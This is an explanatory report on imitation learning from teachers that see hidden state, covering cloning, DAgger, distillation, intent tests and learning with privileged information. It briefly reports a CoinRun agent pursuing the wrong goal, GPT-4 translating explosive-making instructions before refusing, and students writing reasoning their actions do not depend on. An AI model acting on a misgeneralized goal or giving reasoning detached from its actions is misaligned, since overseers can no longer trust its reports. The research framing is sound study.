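# Imitating a teacher that sees hidden state: does the student inherit its intent or only its actions?

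## Teachers that see more than their students

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by having it copy an agent that already acts well. The agent is the teacher (many papers write "expert") and the machine is the student (or "learner"). The teacher can be a person, a planning program or another trained model. Researchers have used imitation learning to teach programs to drive, robots to grasp and language models to fix software, largely because copying a good example is easier than learning to act well by trial and error.

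Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, point out that much of this work tacitly assumes that teacher and student have the same information, but often they do not. A driving program that will have one camera on the road may learn from a teacher that has a full map of the streets and everyone on them. A language model may learn mathematics from a copy of itself that is given the solution. Information that the teacher has during training but the student lacks in use is called privileged information. The term comes from Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist's work on classification, which a later section discusses.

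This kind of training can work very well, but it is less clear what the student learns. It might learn the teacher's intent, roughly the outcome that the teacher's choices still promote when circumstances change. It might learn only the teacher's actions, averaged over the facts the student could not see. Or it might come to rely on a visible cue that happened to accompany those actions.

### What each of them sees

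A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation. The state is the complete condition of the world at a given moment, and an observation is the part of it that reaches the agent. An agent whose observations leave out some of the state works under partial observability. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) represents this with a filter f that turns a state into an observation. If f(s) = f(s′) for two states s and s′, the student's policy must give the same action probabilities in both. For example, if a child is hidden behind a parked van, a forward-facing camera returns the same picture as it would if the child were at home, so a student that has only that picture must treat the two cases alike.

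Memory loosens the restriction, because an agent's history, the record of what it has observed and done so far, can contain information that its latest observation lacks. Mosbach and Behnke (2025), in *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning*, trained a robot hand to lift a requested object out of clutter. Their teacher received the object's exact position from the simulator. Their student received the output of an image model that picks the object out of a camera picture but sometimes loses it, for instance when another object is in the way. The student could use its history of these imperfect detections to estimate a position that no single detection gave it. Language models that act as agents have only their history to work from. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define the state itself as the prompt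 together with everything the agent has done and everything the environment has returned.

Some notation will help. Write s for the part of the situation that both can see, h for the student's history, a for an action, and c for the hidden context, the particular fact that the teacher sees and the student does not. The two policies are then

teacher(a | s, c) and student(a | h)

where the bar means "given". In the formal model of Swamy and colleagues, chance settles c at the start of each episode (one run through the task), and c keeps that value until the next. It can affect how the world responds to an action and also which actions earn a reward. Not every case fits this, since the child behind the van will walk on. But a constant c is the easiest case to reason about, because the student has a whole episode in which to work it out.

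### Copying the teacher's choices

The simplest form of imitation is behavioural cloning. Someone records the teacher at work, pairs each of its actions with what the student would have observed up to that moment, and trains the student to predict the action. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a single recorded action a* it is

−log student(a* | h)

or in words, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to what the teacher in fact did. A student that gave the teacher's action a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11, and one that gave it 0.1 incurs about 2.30. Training adjusts the student so as to lower the average over the whole record. A language model's action is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), so Li and colleagues add up the same quantity token by token. Note that c appears nowhere in the formula. It helped to determine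 a*, and a* is the only route by which it reaches the student.

When the teacher is a model, the student can be trained on the probability the teacher gave to every possible action, not just on the action it chose. This is called distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to compress a large network, or a group of networks, into a small one. They argued that the probabilities of wrong answers carry information that the correct label alone leaves out. For example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is many times more likely to do that than to mistake the BMW for a carrot.

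The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) of distribution Q from distribution P is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, and it is zero only when the two agree. If the teacher is fixed during training, the cross-entropy and the KL divergence of student from teacher differ by a constant, so lowering one lowers the other.

Hinton and colleagues tested how much a student can learn from such probabilities, using handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained by itself made 146. When the smaller one also had to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected one number in the small network that biased it against answering "3", it still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly. They chose the correction that gave the best test score, so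 this figure is somewhat flattering. The small network had learned about the shape of a 3 from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits, which showed, for example, which 2s looked a little like a 3.

In that experiment, the teacher and student received the same images, and the teacher's advantage was its size. This report is about teachers of any size that have information their students lack.

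### Labels for the situations the student reaches

Behavioural cloning is a form of off-policy imitation, in which the student learns from situations that the teacher reached. When the student acts on its own, it reaches others. For example, a small steering error takes a car to a part of the road where the teacher never was. The student has no example to follow there, so its next error is likely to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a student that errs with probability ε in the teacher's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that limit is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, so it guarantees nothing. If mistakes grew only in proportion to T, the limit would be 1.

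Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and it is still the standard way to collect a teacher's labels where the student needs them:

1. Record the teacher at work and train a first student on the record.
2. Let that student act, and keep the situations it gets into, good and bad.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the earlier data, train a new student on everything, and go back to step 2.

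In a common variant, the teacher takes control some of the time, and less often as training goes on, so that a clumsy early student does not fill the training data with situations a better one would never meet. Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger can find a policy whose extra loss grows in proportion to T, if the teacher could recover quickly from any single mistake. DAgger is a form of on-policy imitation because it trains the student on situations the student itself reaches. Li and colleagues recently used it to train a small language model to repair software. Their 4-billion-parameter student resolved 27.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults reported by programmers. This was 3.9 percentage points more than with the best other training method they tried on it.

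DAgger needs a teacher that can answer in any situation, at any time, which is one reason programs make convenient teachers. DAgger alone does not close an information gap between teacher and student. Li and colleagues' teacher read the same history as the student, but when a teacher also knows c, its labels for the student's situations still depend on c, which the student cannot see.

### Observing a thing and setting it

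In the theory of causation, a confounder is a factor that influences two other things and so makes them correlated, even if neither affects the other. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) uses the example of a garden sprinkler. Suppose the sprinkler runs in the dry season and never in the wet one, the seasons are equally long, and it rains on 10% of dry-season days and 50% of wet-season days. Anyone who sees the sprinkler running can conclude that the season is dry and the chance of rain is 10%. The season is the confounder because it influences both the sprinkler and the rain.

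Now suppose someone walks into the garden on a random day of the year and turns the sprinkler on by hand. The running sprinkler is no longer evidence about the season, so the chance of rain is 30%, the average for the year. Causal theory uses the do-operator to distinguish the two cases. P(rain | sprinkler on) is the probability of rain after seeing the sprinkler on, and P(rain | do(sprinkler on)) is the probability after someone turns it on. To compute the second probability, we delete the link from the season to the sprinkler, fix the sprinkler at "on", and leave every other link as it was.

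In imitation learning, the teacher may see a hidden context, c, that the student does not. Swamy and colleagues describe c as an unobserved confounder because it influences both what the teacher does and how the world responds, while the student's record contains only the actions and responses. If a teacher that knows c turns left, that is evidence that something good lies to the left. A student that doesn't know c learns nothing about it from its own choice to turn left, though it may learn something from what happens next. A student that treats its own actions as evidence about c, as if the teacher had chosen them, can go badly wrong, as a later section describes.

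### Four kinds of better-informed teacher

A simulator oracle is a teacher that reads the true state of a simulated world. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), Chen, Zhou and colleagues first trained a driving agent on a ground-truth map of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, using about four hours of driving by a hand-built autopilot. They then used this agent to teach a second one that had a single forward-facing camera. They argue that two stages work better than one because learning to drive from images combines two hard problems, learning to see and learning to act, and the map lets the teacher learn to act without also having to learn to see. Once trained, the teacher could label any situation the student got into with an action for every possible command at once, such as turning left or turning right. The camera-based student completed every task in the original benchmark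 of the CARLA driving simulator, which no earlier system had done.

Using a teacher that sees hidden state can also save money. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) note in *Student-Informed Teacher Training* that expert demonstrations can be prohibitively expensive to collect, whereas a teacher with direct access to the simulator's state learns quickly and then produces labels automatically. Some oracles need no training. Weihs and colleagues observe that researchers often use a shortest-path algorithm with access to the whole floor plan for navigation tasks.

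When the teacher is a human with background knowledge, nobody designed the gap between what the teacher knows and what the student sees. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a driver, who may understand far more of the scene than the car's perception system can register. A driver who slows down near a school at three in the afternoon knows something about schools that is not in the image. Human demonstrations are the most expensive of the four kinds of supervision, and a person cannot label millions of odd situations on request. But the demonstrator can already do the task, the recording includes an action for every moment, and for many tasks no simulator or program can replace the human.

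With language models, it is easy to build a teacher by showing a model the answer. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) use one model as both student and teacher. The student writes an attempt at a problem, such as finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher, which also has a worked solution in its prompt, reads this attempt without writing its own and, at each token, gives its own probabilities for what comes next. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This method is called on-policy self-distillation. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe its teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed".

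The supervision is much denser than in reinforcement learning, which typically gives one verdict, right or wrong, for a whole solution to such problems. Here an attempt of 1,024 tokens yields a comparison at every token across a vocabulary of about 150,000. The method needs fewer generated tokens and no larger model, although Robert and Qader cite a measurement in which a single training step took nearly twice as long as a step of reinforcement learning. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) cut off attempts that had ended in a wrong answer and had a small model continue from the cut. The model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution in view and 37% of the time without it.

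The remaining kind of teacher is a model given a private instruction. A company may have a long prompt that makes its model behave as it wants, but the prompt takes up space and computing time every time the model is used. Context distillation, which goes back at least to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), trains the model to behave the same way without the prompt. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the student answers without the instruction, and a teacher that has the instruction scores the answer token by token. The supervision is again dense and needs no human labels. It is accurate in the sense that the trainer wants to reproduce exactly how the teacher behaves under the instruction.

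These two methods use the KL divergence in opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues mainly use the forward direction, KL(teacher ‖ student), which is large where the student is unlikely to write something the teacher probably would. Ye and colleagues use the reverse, KL(student ‖ teacher), which is large where the student would probably write something the teacher would not. In both, the hidden context enters only through the teacher's probabilities.

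In the example of the child behind the van, the teacher has the map and brakes, the student's camera shows a van, and training lowers the loss by making the student more likely to brake. Because the loss scores only outputs, students that brake for different reasons could all get a low loss. One might brake because someone could be hidden behind the van. Another might brake beside vans about as often as the teacher did (which Weihs and colleagues call policy averaging). A third might brake when the car in front shows its brake lights, if those lights were usually on when the teacher braked in the recordings. These students would drive quite differently on a street with no vans or no car in front. A low loss therefore does not show what else, if anything, the student has learned. The small network that could recognise a 3 without having trained on one is a reason not to assume that a student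 learns only what its examples plainly show.

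## What would count as inheriting an intent

A student could share four things with its teacher, and sharing one does not guarantee sharing the others. It could choose the same actions in situations the training data covers. It could also act as the teacher would in situations the data leaves out. Its actions could depend on the same features of the world, which is roughly what it means to share the teacher's reasons. Or it could have the same goal.

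*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that learns to make coffee from a person's demonstrations. If a bowl always stands next to the cup, the robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl. It then matches the person's actions on every counter in the recordings but cannot make coffee once someone removes the bowl. The researchers' remedy is to have the person put markers on the objects that matter and describe the task in words, so that the robot learns which features the person's actions depend on. They describe this as teaching the robot why to act as well as what to do. But a robot that responds to the cup and not the bowl still might not have the goal of serving coffee, since it might keep carrying the cup to a coffee machine that is broken.

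An intent is the outcome that an agent's choices keep serving when circumstances, cues and available means change. A disposition is a stable tendency to choose the same way across situations, which may or may not amount to an intent. For example, a robot that turns left at every junction has a disposition, but it need not be trying to reach anything on the left.

### The parcel and the lamp

Suppose a parcel is on one of two shelves with equal probability. The teacher sees which shelf it is on and walks straight there. The student cannot see the parcel, but it sees a lamp that points to the correct shelf 90% of the time. Finding the parcel earns 1 point, and going to the wrong shelf earns 0. Before choosing a shelf, either can stop and check, which reveals where the parcel is but subtracts 0.05 points.

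Now train the student by behavioural cloning on a long record of the teacher's trips. When the lamp pointed left, the teacher went left 90% of the time, so the student gets the lowest loss by giving left a probability of 0.9 and right a probability of 0.1. If it then acts by sampling from these probabilities, it succeeds when it follows a correct lamp or goes against a wrong one:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

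The clone would do better if it always followed the lamp, which succeeds 90% of the time. Checking is better still, at 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. But the teacher never checks, because it already knows where the parcel is, so the clone never checks either. The loss even penalises checking. It averages about 0.33 for the clone, but would be about 1.02 for a student that checked half the time and otherwise chose as the clone does.

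Then suppose the lamp breaks and points at random. The average value of a trip under each policy is:

| Student's policy | Lamp correct 90% of the time | Lamp random |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the cloned probabilities | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Always follow the lamp | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Always check | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The teacher gets 1 in both columns. The student whose results come closest to the teacher's does something the teacher never did. A close match between a student's actions and the teacher's is therefore poor evidence that the student has inherited the teacher's intent.

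The example suggests three better tests. One is to break the cue, as above, and see whether the student stops relying on it. This test is fair only if the student can tell that the cue is broken. A person who wanted the parcel would also follow the lamp to the wrong shelf if they had no reason to doubt it. So the tester should tell the student that the lamp is faulty, or let it see the lamp fail several times in a row.

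Another test is to block the student's usual way of reaching the goal, for example by putting a trolley across the aisle to the left shelf and leaving a longer way round. A student trying to get the parcel should take the longer way, whereas one that has only learned to turn left when the lamp points left may drive into the trolley. Failure is ambiguous here too, since a student could have the right goal but be bad at finding routes. The tester can check for this by seeing whether the student gets round obstacles in other tasks.

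The third test gives the student a chance to check the hidden state. This is especially useful when the teacher has privileged information, because the student cannot pass by repeating what the teacher did. The test can also vary the price of checking. With a working lamp, checking is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.10, and with a random lamp if it costs less than 0.50. A student whose goal is to get the parcel cheaply should therefore check at 0.05, stop when the price rises to 0.20, and start again at 0.20 if it learns that the lamp has failed. A habit of checking would not produce this pattern.

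### Causal definitions of intention

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply it to machines. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build on the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. They assume that the agent has beliefs about what causes what, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each way things could turn out. Write EU for expected utility, the average utility weighted by the agent's beliefs. Then an agent that does a intends to affect a set of outcomes O if there is an alternative action a′ for which

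EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it)

and no smaller part of O would be enough. In other words, if O were going to turn out that way regardless, the agent would have no further reason to prefer a. In the parcel example, walking to the correct shelf is worth 1 to the teacher and staying put is worth 0. If someone were going to bring the parcel anyway, staying put would also be worth 1, so the teacher intends to affect whether it gets the parcel. Its walk also wears down the floor, but fixing the state of the floor would not make staying put any better. The wear is a side effect.

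Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) add that an intended outcome must be the best of those the agent considers possible. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that this condition gives wrong answers. In their example, a program recommends videos and gets its reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the program but one it cannot cause. Under the 2018 definition, the program intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues instead define intent by the particular outcomes, in particular circumstances, that gave the agent its reason to act. They prove that under their definition an agent can intend only what it believes its decision causes.

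Applying this definition requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities, which nobody can simply read off a neural network. So Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an outcome was part of the agent's reason for acting if the agent changes what it does when that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change.

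They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. In the standard training levels, the coin is always at the far right. Di Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent on these levels, and when they put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. An agent trained on levels with coins in many different places did go for the coin wherever it was. Both agents learned from rewards and had no teacher to copy, and the first shows that a learner can pick up the wrong goal even when its training rewards the right one.

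Language models are harder to assess. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin. It told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that getting help to the user was part of the reason for its first answer. But they also asked it to translate French instructions for making an explosive. It did so, then refused when they repeated the request and added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the remark may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Either way,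 a remark meant only to guarantee an outcome also affected GPT-4's answer in another way, and this could happen in almost any test that changes a prompt.

This method complements the three tests from the parcel example. Ward and colleagues remove the need for the action and see whether the agent stops, while the parcel tests keep the need and change what would meet it. A student that stays put when the parcel has already arrived and also checks when the lamp fails gives much better evidence of intent than one that only stays put, because the second student might be staying put only because the situation is unfamiliar.

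### An argument that intent does not transfer

The parcel example shows that a student can fail to inherit its teacher's intent. There is also a more general argument for expecting this:

1. The loss depends only on the student's outputs.
2. Many different goals would lead to those outputs.
3. Training settles on whichever policy is easiest to learn from what the student observes.
4. The teacher's true goal is often not the easiest thing to learn.

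If all four premises are true, a student might still end up with the teacher's goal, but copying the teacher well would be little evidence that it had. Each premise is open to objection.

One objection to the first is that a teacher's outputs can include its reasons. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student can train on that text too. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 had to get a user to say "banana", and its instructions stated that the user would say this only after saying "monkey". Its written reasoning matched its behaviour, giving "monkey" as the first step and moving on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey". But a student can get a low loss by writing the same kind of text as its teacher even if its later actions don't depend on that text. Suppose the teacher in the parcel example writes, "The parcel is on the left, so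 I will go left." The cloned student will write this 90% of the time when the lamp points left, although it has not seen the parcel. A statement of the goal, such as "I need to find the parcel", would be more useful to a student that already understands language, but the tests would still have to show whether the student acts on it.

Varied training data can weaken the second premise, but only by ruling out goals that would have led this teacher to act differently. A wider range of situations rules out more of these, as it did in CoinRun, and a later section covers methods that infer a teacher's reward from its behaviour. But one possible goal is to walk to the parcel if its location is known, and another is to get the parcel, finding out where it is if necessary. A teacher that always knows where the parcel is will act the same way under both, however many trips the record contains and however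 often the lamp breaks, and this part of the problem is specific to privileged information.

The third premise is a generalisation about training, and what is easy to learn depends on what the student has already learned. A network that starts with random weights has no concept of fetching a parcel, so it will probably learn to use the lamp. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about people fetching things, and may readily interpret the teacher's trips as attempts to get the parcel. It might then check when it has the chance, though no demonstration included a check. This is probably the best objection to the argument, but recognising the teacher's goal does not help the student predict which shelf the teacher will choose, because the student still has only the lamp to go on. Cloning therefore gives the student no incentive to use what it has learned about goals, and if checking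 is an available action, the loss makes the student less likely to check.

The fourth premise assumes that there is a true goal, but a trained model may not have one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on how one models the situation. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have taken one that pays the same and pleases his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative considered is having no job, but only to impress her if it is the other job. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models fit the assumptions behind their definition. But if there is no fact about what a model intends, this counts equally against the claim that intent does transfer. The tests would also still show a difference between students, since with a random lamp one student's trips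 are worth 0.95 and another's 0.50, however one describes their goals.

### What children copy

Children bring a lot of prior knowledge to imitation, and psychologists have tested whether they copy acts or goals. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) gave 18-month-olds five unfamiliar objects, such as a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull and a box with a button to press with a stick. Ten children saw an adult succeed three times with each object. Another ten saw him try and fail three times, because his hand slipped off the dumbbell or the stick missed the button. Each child then had 20 seconds with the object. Those who had seen only failures completed the act in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for those who had seen it done. In the two control groups, the rate was 24% for children who saw no demonstration and 20% for those who saw an adult handle the objects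 without attempting the act. Behavioural cloning on the failed attempts would have trained a student to repeat the failures.

In a second experiment, with 60 children, a machine with pincers made the same slipping movements on the dumbbell. Only 10% of the children who watched it then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60% of those who watched a person, so the movements alone do not seem to explain the result. But when the adult had merely handled the objects with no evident goal, nine out of ten children also reproduced at least one of his arbitrary movements.

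*The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* notes that other researchers have asked whether the task shows that children understand intentions or only desires. This matters little for the contrast between acts and goals, since understanding either would take a child beyond the movements. A more important difference from the parcel example is that the children could see everything relevant about the dumbbell, and only the adult's aim was hidden from them.

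Experiments on whether infants also consider an adult's reasons have been harder to interpret. In 2002 Gergely, Bekkering and Király had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. The infants were more likely to copy this when her hands were free than when she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. They suggested that an adult with free hands must have had some reason to use her head, whereas an adult with full hands had no choice. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) got the same result in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were not. They then had the adult wear the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up, so that the infants were used to it. This time 11 of 15 infants copied her, even though her hands were just as full.

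Beisert and colleagues conclude that the blanket had distracted the infants in the original experiment. Their other manipulation, which put red smiley faces on the table while the adult's hands were free, gave weaker support. In that condition 8 of 15 infants copied her, which did not differ significantly from either original condition. Another theory is that infants copy the head touch when the adult, like them, has her hands on the table for balance. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* describes evidence for this theory, but Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) dispute it in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*. The theory also does not explain why infants copied an adult whose hands were under a familiar blanket. Whichever theory is right, the infants' behaviour looked like a response to reasons, yet it changed when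 the experimenters altered something that should have been irrelevant to those reasons.

Older children sometimes copy actions that plainly do nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, showed 12 young chimpanzees and 16 three- and four-year-olds how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then into a hole in the front, which led to the reward. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was clear, so the barrier was visible. An observer of the opaque box is much like a student whose teacher has privileged information, because only the demonstrator can tell which actions matter.

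Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box made a median of 59% of their stick insertions into the useless top hole, and this fell to 6% when they moved on to the clear box. For children the figures were 71% and 80%, even though the experimenter had told them they could do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and had left the room. Horner and Whiten suggest that the children may have copied the useless step because they took it to be deliberate. They cite another experiment in which three-year-olds left out a mistake when the demonstrator said "Oops" after making it. If that is right, a child who copies every movement may be trying to do what the adult intended, so exact copying does not show that the child missed the goal.

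The other six chimpanzees started with the clear box and mostly ignored the top hole. When they moved to the opaque box, they could no longer see the barrier, but the median share of insertions into the top hole was still only 8%. They seem to have used what they had learned about the inside of the box.

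## Privileged information in classification

A program may benefit during training from information that it will not have later. Machine-learning researchers first formalised this for classification, in which a program assigns each input to a category. Ordinary training data consist of pairs (x, y), an input and its correct label. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, used triples (x, x*, y), where x* is a teacher's additional description of the example. The program has x* only during training and must classify new inputs from x alone.

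For example, a hospital may want to predict before an operation whether a patient will be well three weeks after it. Here x is what the doctors know beforehand and y is the outcome. Records of past patients also contain x*, such as complications during surgery and symptoms in the following two weeks. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives this example and another in which x is a biopsy image, y is whether it shows cancer, and x* is a pathologist's written report on the image. There may be no time to consult a pathologist during an operation, so a program that needs only the image would be useful.

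They were motivated by the observation that people seem to need far fewer examples than machines do, perhaps because human teachers give explanations as well as answers. These explanations can be quite loose. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a summary of the 2009 work, describes an experiment on telling a handwritten 5 from an 8 in 10-by-10-pixel images. The privileged information was an expert's "poetic" description of each digit, converted into 21 numbers for qualities such as stability and aggressiveness.

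### SVM+ step by step

Vapnik and Vashist's method, SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. A linear SVM gives each input x the score w·x + b, where w contains one weight for each feature and b is a constant. It assigns the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training aims for a score of at least 1 on every positive example and at most −1 on every negative one. This isn't always possible, so the SVM allows each example some slack, the amount by which its score misses the target. A cancerous biopsy, labeled +1, needs no slack if its score is 1.4. It needs 0.7 if its score is 0.3, and 1.5 if its score is −0.5, which misclassifies it. Slack measures how hard an example is for the classifier.

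An ordinary SVM has to estimate the weights and a separate slack for every training example. Vapnik and Izmailov suggest this is why it learns slowly when no boundary separates the two classes perfectly. If an oracle supplied the slack each example needs under the best possible rule, the SVM would only have to find the weights. No real teacher knows these numbers, but a pathologist's report may indicate which images are hard. "Aggressive proliferation" of abnormal cells suggests an easy case, and small clusters "of unclear origin" suggest a difficult one.

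SVM+ therefore predicts the slack from the privileged description, using a correcting function w*·x* + d with its own weights w* and constant d. In the form that Pechyony and Vapnik (2010) give in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, training minimises

½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C Σᵢ (w*·xᵢ* + d)

subject to two constraints for every training example i:

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·xᵢ* + d)

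w*·xᵢ* + d ≥ 0

The term ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small, which leaves a wide margin between the boundary and the examples that need no slack. The term (γ/2)‖w*‖² keeps the correcting function simple, so it cannot give each example an arbitrary amount of slack. The sum is the total slack, and C sets how heavily it is penalized. The first constraint requires each example to be on the correct side by a margin of 1, less the slack predicted from its description. The second constraint prevents negative slack.

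After training, the classifier labels a new biopsy by the sign of w·x + b, without using w*, d or x*. The reports affected this rule only by changing how hard training tried to fit each image. *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM* (Lapin, Hein and Schiele, 2014) relates SVM+ to a weighted SVM, which gives some training examples more weight than others. Lapin, Hein and Schiele found that, with plenty of data for choosing the weights, a weighted SVM could outperform SVM+ without privileged information.

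SVM+ can also ignore an unhelpful teacher. Gavrilov explains that its possible solutions include that of an ordinary SVM, which it approaches as γ goes to zero. This makes SVM+ more flexible, but the user has to tune four settings instead of two.

### The gain in learning rate

The main theoretical claim for privileged information is that it lets a learner improve faster as training examples are added. With n examples, the gap between the learned rule's error rate and that of the best rule of the same kind is guaranteed to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n if some rule fits all the data perfectly, but may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n if none does. Ignoring constants, a gap of one percentage point takes 100 examples at the fast rate and 10,000 at the slow one. The hope was that a good teacher could provide the fast rate even when no rule fits perfectly.

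Pechyony and Vapnik proved that this is possible under certain conditions. They analysed a simplified relative of SVM+ that chooses a decision rule and a correcting function together. Apart from some technical assumptions, they required two things:

- Some available correcting function must reproduce, example by example, the losses of the best decision rule. In other words, x* must show exactly where the best rule will struggle.
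- Learning the decision rule and the correcting function jointly must itself be a problem with a fast rate.

If the first condition fails, the bound still shrinks at the rate 1/n, but its limit may be higher than the best rule's error.

Pechyony and Vapnik also constructed a problem in which the teacher provably helps. In one version, the best rule is wrong on 23% of cases, and a very different rule is wrong on 26%. An ordinary learner needs many examples to tell which is better. The teacher describes the cases so that no correcting function can make the inferior rule look nearly as good, and the convergence rate improves from 1/√n to 1/n over a wide range of sample sizes. So the gain is possible, but the teacher had to design the descriptions to produce it. They left open when SVM+ itself is provably better than an SVM.

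Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, later found a mistake in the proof. Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed that the capacity of the joint problem is the sum of the capacities of the decision rules and the correcting functions. Capacity here means VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of rules can label in every possible way. Sharoni and Sabato gave a counterexample in which the decision rules and the correcting functions each have capacity d, but the joint problem has capacity 3d rather than 2d. They also proved that the joint capacity is at most about 14 times the sum (plus one), so the mistake seems to affect the constant in the bound more than the rate.

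Their other result is more restrictive. When each classification is scored only as right or wrong, the worst-case guarantee can beat that of ordinary learning only if the capacity of the correcting functions is at most about 2.25 times that of the decision rules, so a privileged description is most clearly useful when it is simple. Without further assumptions, this limit excludes many natural uses, such as training on high-resolution scans to classify low-resolution ones.

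### Similarity control and knowledge transfer

Vapnik and Izmailov distinguish two ways a teacher can help. One is similarity control, which SVM+ uses. An SVM can be written as a comparison between a new input and the training examples, each of which has its own influence on the result. These influences depend on how similar the training inputs are to one another and, in SVM+, also on how similar the teacher's descriptions of them are. SVM+ can therefore take into account that two biopsies have nearly identical reports even when their images have little in common as pixels.

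The other is knowledge transfer, which tries to reconstruct the useful parts of the description from the input. The program first learns a rule that classifies examples using x*, and breaks this rule into a few components. It then learns to estimate each component from x, and builds a classifier on these estimates. For the biopsies, this could mean learning to estimate from the pixels how fast abnormal cells are spreading, and using the estimate to diagnose cancer.

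They tested a version of this on aerial video, detecting targets on the ground with a wide-view, low-resolution camera that gave 15 features. For training, they also had a narrow-view, high-resolution camera that gave 116. They estimated all 116 from the 15 and trained an SVM on the 15 features and the estimates together. With 192 training examples, the most they tried, this closed almost 70% of the gap in error rate between an SVM using the low-resolution camera and one using the high-resolution camera. The SVM using the high-resolution camera still made only half as many errors.

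According to a footnote, no rule based on x* can beat the best possible rule based on x, "since all information originates in" x. This is true when x* is a pathologist's report written from the same image, but not when x* describes complications during surgery, which the patient's earlier records do not determine.

### Generalized distillation

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, combined Vapnik's idea with the distillation of Hinton and colleagues. Their method, generalized distillation, works with any kind of classifier and has three steps:

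1. Train a teacher to predict y from x*.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities for every training example, after dividing its raw scores by a temperature T.
3. Train a student to predict y from x, using both the true labels and the teacher's probabilities.

A higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme. If the teacher's scores for "cancer" and "healthy" are 4 and 0, its probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 4. The student's loss on each example is

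(1 − λ) × (cross-entropy with the true label) + λ × (cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities)

where λ, the imitation weight, is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the student ignores the teacher, and at λ = 1 it learns only from the teacher.

This is Hinton's distillation when x* is the same as x and the teacher is the larger model, and Vapnik's paradigm when x* is a richer description and the teacher is the simpler model. The teacher's probabilities serve much the same purpose as slack in SVM+, because they distinguish obvious cases of cancer from borderline ones.

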